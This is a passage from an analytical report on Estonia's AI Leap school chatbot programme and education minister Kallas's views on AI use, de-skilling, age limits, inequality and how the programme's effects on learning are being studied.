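Teachers themselves also ask for time. A teacher at Märjamaa Gymnasium asked colleagues in online groups what they needed to use AI well, and reported the answers in Õpetajate Leht's *Mida õpetajad tegelikult vajavad, et tehisintellekti ajastul toime tulla?* (2026). They wanted time, practical examples, training and clear agreements. The writer concluded that teachers lacked time rather than interest, though those who answer such a question online are probably more interested in AI than most teachers.

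A planned study of teachers' working time and tasks may provide better figures. If it measures how long teachers spend on feedback and paperwork, it will show the maximum time AI could save. Kallas told Õpetajate Leht in October that the reaction to the study's announcement had surprised her.

### How many teachers use AI?

At first, far fewer teachers than students used AI. Piret Oppi, AI Leap's programme manager, gives the figures in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). In early 2024, 90% of Estonian upper secondary students had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers in the same study said they had never used it in their work. In spring 2026, AI Leap surveyed nearly 800 teachers in its own programme, and 95% had used AI in their work.

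Teachers' use of AI has almost certainly grown, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The teachers in the second survey had received accounts and training from the programme, and those who rarely use AI may have been less likely to answer. Scoala9 reported that 4,900 teachers were involved, so about one in six responded. If the rest used AI at the 2024 rate of 53%, the overall share would be about 60%. The real share is probably higher, because the teachers who didn't respond also had accounts and training, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

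In both survey figures, a teacher who once asked ChatGPT for a worksheet counts the same as one who has rebuilt a whole course, so neither figure measures good teaching. Oppi herself warns that frequent use of AI does not make a teacher ready to teach with it, and that teachers need to see students' questions, reasons and corrections as well as their answers.

Progress also varies between schools. A participant in AI Leap's student programme visited five upper secondary schools between February and April 2026 and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes the gap between schools as the biggest surprise and reports that people in some of them did not even know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools cannot represent the whole country, but schools where people lack these skills need basic help before their teachers can make much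 use of the autonomy Kallas offers.

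## What harms does she fear, and are the fears well founded?

Kallas most fears over-reliance on AI. In November 2025 she told Earp that the generation with AI on its phones "will be de-skilling". She expected young people to become worse at remembering, understanding, writing and grasping complex problems, because they would delegate all of this to AI. She said she herself had used AI for cognitive offloading as well as for deeper thinking.

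Nobody can yet test a claim about a whole generation, because ChatGPT has been public for only four years. The evidence on current students is worrying but mostly indirect. In PISA 2025, students who used chatbots for schoolwork scored on average about 20 points lower in science than those who did not, according to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, warned that this does not show chatbots caused the difference. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) also reports that scores were lower where AI wrote the essay, unless lessons taught students to check its work. Weaker students may ask chatbots for more help, and schools that teach checking may be better in other ways.

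The same problem affects a University of Tartu survey of 231 programming students. Research in Estonia (2025) reported the survey under the heading that AI may hinder performance, but students who struggle with programming have more reason to ask a chatbot for code. The Turkish trial is better evidence that a chatbot that gives answers can reduce learning, because the researchers assigned the chatbots, though it lasted only four sessions.

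A survey by the think tank ThinkYoung supports Kallas's view that guidance matters. It covered 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, including Estonia, in spring 2026. The survey found that 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so. Among students without a teacher's guidance, 36% had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Students who know the rules may be less willing to admit breaking them, so the real difference could be smaller.

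### Offloading and outsourcing

In April 2026 Kallas told Scoala9 that students could use "cognitive outsourcing", which means giving AI part of the mental work, such as memorising or analysing. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the AI does all the work. Schools can cope with outsourcing, she said, "as long as we are capable of analysing what we outsourced".

The same request can therefore be either outsourcing or offloading. Suppose two students have a chatbot translate a text for their German homework. The student who knows enough German to notice a wrong tense and correct it is outsourcing, while the one who has to accept whatever appears on the screen is offloading.

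The distinction is useful, but the Turkish trial showed that students may not know which side of it they are on. A teacher could find out by giving the class a chatbot answer that contains a mistake and seeing who notices.

Kallas's distinction also covers only a single task, although the harm she fears would develop over years of schooling. If the first student never translates anything herself again, her German will get worse, and eventually she too will fail to notice the wrong tense.

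### Calculators and search engines

Kallas reassures people by comparing AI to the calculator. She told Scoala9 that critics had expected calculators to turn people into "idiots", but that students now finish grade 12 "at a higher level than in the 1960s, because of calculators". The following month she told Politico that "we should think of it like a calculator", and added that AI's value depends on how and when students use it.

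Research on calculators supports a more modest claim. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was grade 4, where sustained use seemed to harm the basic skills of average students. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found that calculators improved both calculation and problem solving when students could use them in lessons and tests. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm.

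These reviews compared students with and without calculators. They cannot explain a difference between today's school leavers and those of the 1960s, because curricula, teaching and the share of young people who reach grade 12 have all changed. Kallas gave no evidence that the level had risen or that calculators had raised it.

A chatbot also does much more than a calculator. Suppose a shop takes 25% off an €80 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price. A student with a calculator still has to see that the second discount applies to €60, which makes the price €54. If she adds the discounts and takes off 35%, the calculator will show €52, which is wrong. A chatbot can read a photo of the problem, choose the method and explain the answer.

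Students do seem to hand this sort of problem to AI. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes a June 2026 paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which found changes in how students did mathematics that grew over nearly three years. The changes appeared only in problems that are easy to give to AI, and they disappeared under supervision. A general loss of ability or effort would probably have affected other problems too. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, worried that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

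Web search is a closer comparison, because a search engine supplies content. Kallas said people had feared that students would stop memorising, but that students became "much more skilled in analysing information very fast". Estonia's latest PISA results give this claim little support. They show weaker skills in evaluating and combining information, and many more students who read hastily. Students using a search engine also have to choose between pages and combine what they find, whereas a chatbot does this for them.

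Kallas herself weakened the comparison later in the same interview, when she said that Europe had stopped teaching facts because they were a click away, "and that was a mistake".

### Facts by heart

She thinks this mistake damaged critical thinking. In May 2026 she told Politico that students who lack a "basic structure of knowledge" cannot learn to think critically. For example, she said, they have to know that the Second World War started in 1939.

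The date is a good example because Soviet accounts of the "Great Patriotic War" begin in 1941. A student who knows that the world war began in 1939, and that the Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940, will notice what such an account leaves out. A student who doesn't know these dates has no reason to look them up, even though it would take only seconds.

Kallas's memories of Soviet schooling show, however, that facts are not enough. Training in reasoning can also help. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment by Bocconi University and OpenAI with more than 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning both improved students' work on a university assignment, in different ways. This suggests that a chatbot does not make thinking skills redundant, but the improvement does not show what students could do later without ChatGPT.

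Her account of what went wrong in European schools is harder to assess. She told Scoala9 that schools "started devaluing knowledge learning and memorising" when digital technology arrived in the 1990s, and that literacy, numeracy and problem solving had been "declining for a generation". But when St. Gallen Business Review asked her about the fall in results since 2018, she blamed widening social gaps, too little support for immigrant children and the pandemic. All of these may have contributed, but she has not said how much of the decline she attributes to schools devaluing knowledge and memorising.

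Estonia began a national programme to put computers in schools in 1997, and its students did well. Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, still calls Estonian education "very knowledge-heavy", according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments. This fits Kallas's view that what schools teach matters more than whether they have computers, though one country's success does not prove it.

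Her defence of learning facts seems to contradict her statement that students can outsource memorising and analysing. The most sensible reading is that children should first learn facts, reading and arithmetic without AI, then hand over some of the work when they are older and know enough to judge the result. Kallas told Politico much the same, and said students should keep writing by hand and taking notes because this helps them remember. She may also mean that AI can help students memorise, for instance by quizzing them, while they still do the remembering.

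This reading has a weakness, because knowledge depends on the subject as well as on age. A 17-year-old who is good at history may be a complete beginner in genetics and unable to judge a chatbot's analysis of an inheritance pattern. That student should work through several patterns herself before asking a chatbot to analyze one.

Analysis is also the skill that Kallas most wants upper secondary schools to teach. Students lose little if AI does their tenth similar analysis, but they lose more if it does their first. Kallas has not said how many they should do themselves before handing the work to AI.

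### No AI before grade 7

Kallas is clearer about age. She told Scoala9 that "early years from the first grade until grade six should not use AI." Estonian children start school at seven, so this covers them until they are about 13.

Her age limit puts her closer to more cautious governments than her reputation suggests. In September 2026 New York City blocked AI in its public schools up to grade 8, for roughly 600,000 students, and limited high school students to specific uses. Los Angeles announced its own restrictions hours later, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). New York's students leave grade 8 at about 14, only about a year after Kallas would let Estonian children start using AI.

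It is also hard to reconcile with her main argument against bans. She told Politico that regulating AI out of school risks "significant cognitive decline because the students will be using it anyway". Many 12-year-olds also use AI anyway. Visak said of basic school (grades 1 to 9) that "we are not blind" and know that pupils use AI on a massive scale (Õpetajate Leht, *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026).

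The best argument for the limit is that young children have the most to lose. A child who lets AI do her reading and arithmetic doesn't learn skills that every later subject needs, and the grade 4 result for calculators suggests the same. A school can also teach children about AI's mistakes without having them use it. But the limit doesn't stop children from using AI for homework, where Kallas would probably rely on parents, as she does with social media.

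AI Leap is at least as cautious as she is. Its chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, told an Irish parliamentary committee that AI Leap was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, because it did not yet expect pupils that young to have the critical thinking skills needed (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

Kallas's limit does not cover grades 7 to 9, and the student accounts have not reached them. Most of the 15-year-olds in the PISA survey were in these grades, and well over half of those surveyed used chatbots for learning every week. If unguided use does the damage Kallas describes, much of it may happen before students reach AI Leap.

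### Equal accounts, unequal use

Kallas fears several kinds of inequality. One is unfairness within a class. If teachers do not plan for AI, she told Scoala9, it becomes "a random tool that some kids use and some kids do not". A student who takes three hours to write an essay may then get the same mark as one who took five minutes with a chatbot. The teacher has to say which parts of the assignment allow AI, as Kallas recommends, because giving both students an account does not solve this problem.

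She also worries about gaps between social groups. She told St. Gallen Business Review that inequality in European education was growing "with each new data point", and that schools no longer worked as a social elevator. Estonia keeps children of all abilities in the same classes until they are 16, and she told Earp that its teachers work hard on "levelling up" those who are behind. Giving every student an account continues this tradition. In June 2025 RTÉ paraphrased the hope behind the accounts as equality in the use of AI, with no socio-economic gaps.

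Accounts can make access more equal, but most students already had access to free chatbots, and how well they use them is a bigger problem. The Estonian Human Development Report warns that AI mainly benefits students who can already plan and monitor their own learning, while less independent students risk becoming passive users. The gap between two students with the same account can grow if one asks the chatbot to test her on a chapter and explain her mistakes, while the other asks for a summary and stops reading.

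A Socratic chatbot could narrow that gap by making the second student think, but only if he uses it. By May 2026, 37% of invited students had not opened an account, and AI Leap's published totals do not show whether they were mostly weak students, strong ones or a mixture. Figures broken down by school and by earlier grades would be better evidence about equality than the total.

The order in which schools joined was also a problem, because vocational schools had to wait until the programme's second year. Visak said that some of their heads had been almost angry with him, and that he knew of no vocational school that did not want to join. Kallas extended compulsory education partly because about 10% of boys stopped after lower secondary school. Many of those who now stay on will go to vocational schools, so the delay affected some of the students she most wants to help.

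Interviews at five upper secondary schools also give some idea of how unequal AI use looks in practice. Helis Luks, an AI Leap intern, conducted them in spring 2026 and wrote in Õpetajate Leht that most of the schools had no clear rules on when and how to use AI, so the decision often fell to individual teachers. The biggest difference was between schools whose leaders had decided early to use AI more and schools that had barely dealt with it.

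Luks also found differences between students:

- Those who wanted to learn and were critical of AI mostly used it for drafts and structure.
- The largest group mainly wanted results. They trusted AI's answers but checked them.
- A group at risk wanted results and used AI superficially. Luks thought they might not develop learning skills or recognise false information.

Her categories fit the Human Development Report's warning, but interviews with 22 students cannot show how common each category is. Students may also have told an AI Leap intern that they check more than they do. The finding about schools is still a problem for Kallas, because she relies on teachers' freedom to decide. Without help for the schools that are behind, that freedom will leave some students with much better guidance than others.

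### Models trained mainly on English

According to *Lecture notes*, Kallas raised concerns in Melbourne in November 2025 about models trained largely on English-language, North American content, and about students who choose to write to them in English. For example, an Estonian student who asks for help with an essay on democracy might get an outline built around the American Congress. Even if all the facts were correct, the student could learn little about Estonia's parliament.

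The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics takes the concern further in its 2026 risk analysis, which AI Leap commissioned. The analysis lists 12 possible harms. One is that a chatbot without enough grounding in Estonian materials could threaten the language and culture. Another is that a foreign supplier's product could convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The Centre stresses that these are scenarios and may not happen.

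Apolitical reports that AI Leap has responded by making the school chatbot reply only in Estonian, except in language lessons. AI Leap also works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve how the models handle Estonian language and culture, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

The chatbot replies in Estonian, which protects the language but makes equality harder to achieve. Kallas says students in Russian-language schools have been about a year behind those in Estonian-language schools. A student from a Russian-language school who is stuck in chemistry gets the chatbot's questions in her second language, while ordinary ChatGPT will explain the same thing in Russian. She gets practice in Estonian, but she also has another reason to use ChatGPT instead.

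### What students think

Many Estonian students share the minister's fears. Between March and May 2026, 950 upper secondary students discussed AI at 18 schools, in events that AI Leap organised with youth and student associations. They most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, and they wanted clear agreements on its use, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

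Some of the students Luks interviewed feared that using AI would make them stupid, or make others think they could not cope alone. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal found a small group who rejected AI altogether, for ethical or environmental reasons or because they feared becoming dependent on it. One worried about "brain atrophy" (Shah, 2026, *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*). Others tried to bypass the school chatbot's restrictions to get direct answers.

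Opinions of the school chatbot, Iti, are mixed. Luks's interviewees said it explained things well and made them think, but some found its guiding questions too easy, and it still made things up. Its refusal to hand over answers helped some students and annoyed others. Park reports a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning the share of critics exceeded the share of enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points.

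The teachers in Luks's interviews were much more sceptical of AI than the students, and some tried to keep it out of the classroom. In AI Leap's own survey, 723 teachers estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week.

Students' worries are encouraging in one way, because people who fear losing a skill have a reason to practise it. But worry does not reliably change behaviour, and a student can fear brain atrophy and still have a chatbot write her essay.

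### What AI Leap's researchers measure

The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to find out how the school chatbot affects learning and under what conditions. According to Apolitical, the researchers combine chat logs with standardised tests, and track motivation, persistence, learning strategies and how well students regulate their own learning. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), change over time is of interest because a final exam alone cannot show how AI affects a student's progress.

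Kallas told Politico that the researchers would use anonymised data on what students ask, how long they stay, and whether they discuss a topic in depth or just check facts. The data could show whether use of the school chatbot looks more like offloading or outsourcing. But a long conversation is not always thoughtful, and a student who checks one date while writing her own essay may be using the chatbot well.

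The first findings were due in late 2026. OpenAI's November report on AI Leap's first year had figures on use and satisfaction but no results on learning. According to Park, OpenAI writes that such figures are not evidence of learning and advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. That is good advice for Estonia, where OpenAI both supplies the school chatbot and takes part in the trial.

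The trial also has few students without access to serve as a comparison group, because almost every upper secondary school joined in the first year. Researchers can still compare versions of the chatbot, or ways of using it, but this would show which works better, not whether students needed the chatbot at all.

The other difficulty is that Iti's logs do not cover the use Kallas fears most, because they do not record what students ask ordinary ChatGPT at home. If Iti questions a student about an essay and she then has ChatGPT write it, the logs will contain only the conversation with Iti. Tests without AI can show whether she has learned to write, but if she hasn't, the researchers will also have to ask students about the chatbots they use elsewhere to find out why.
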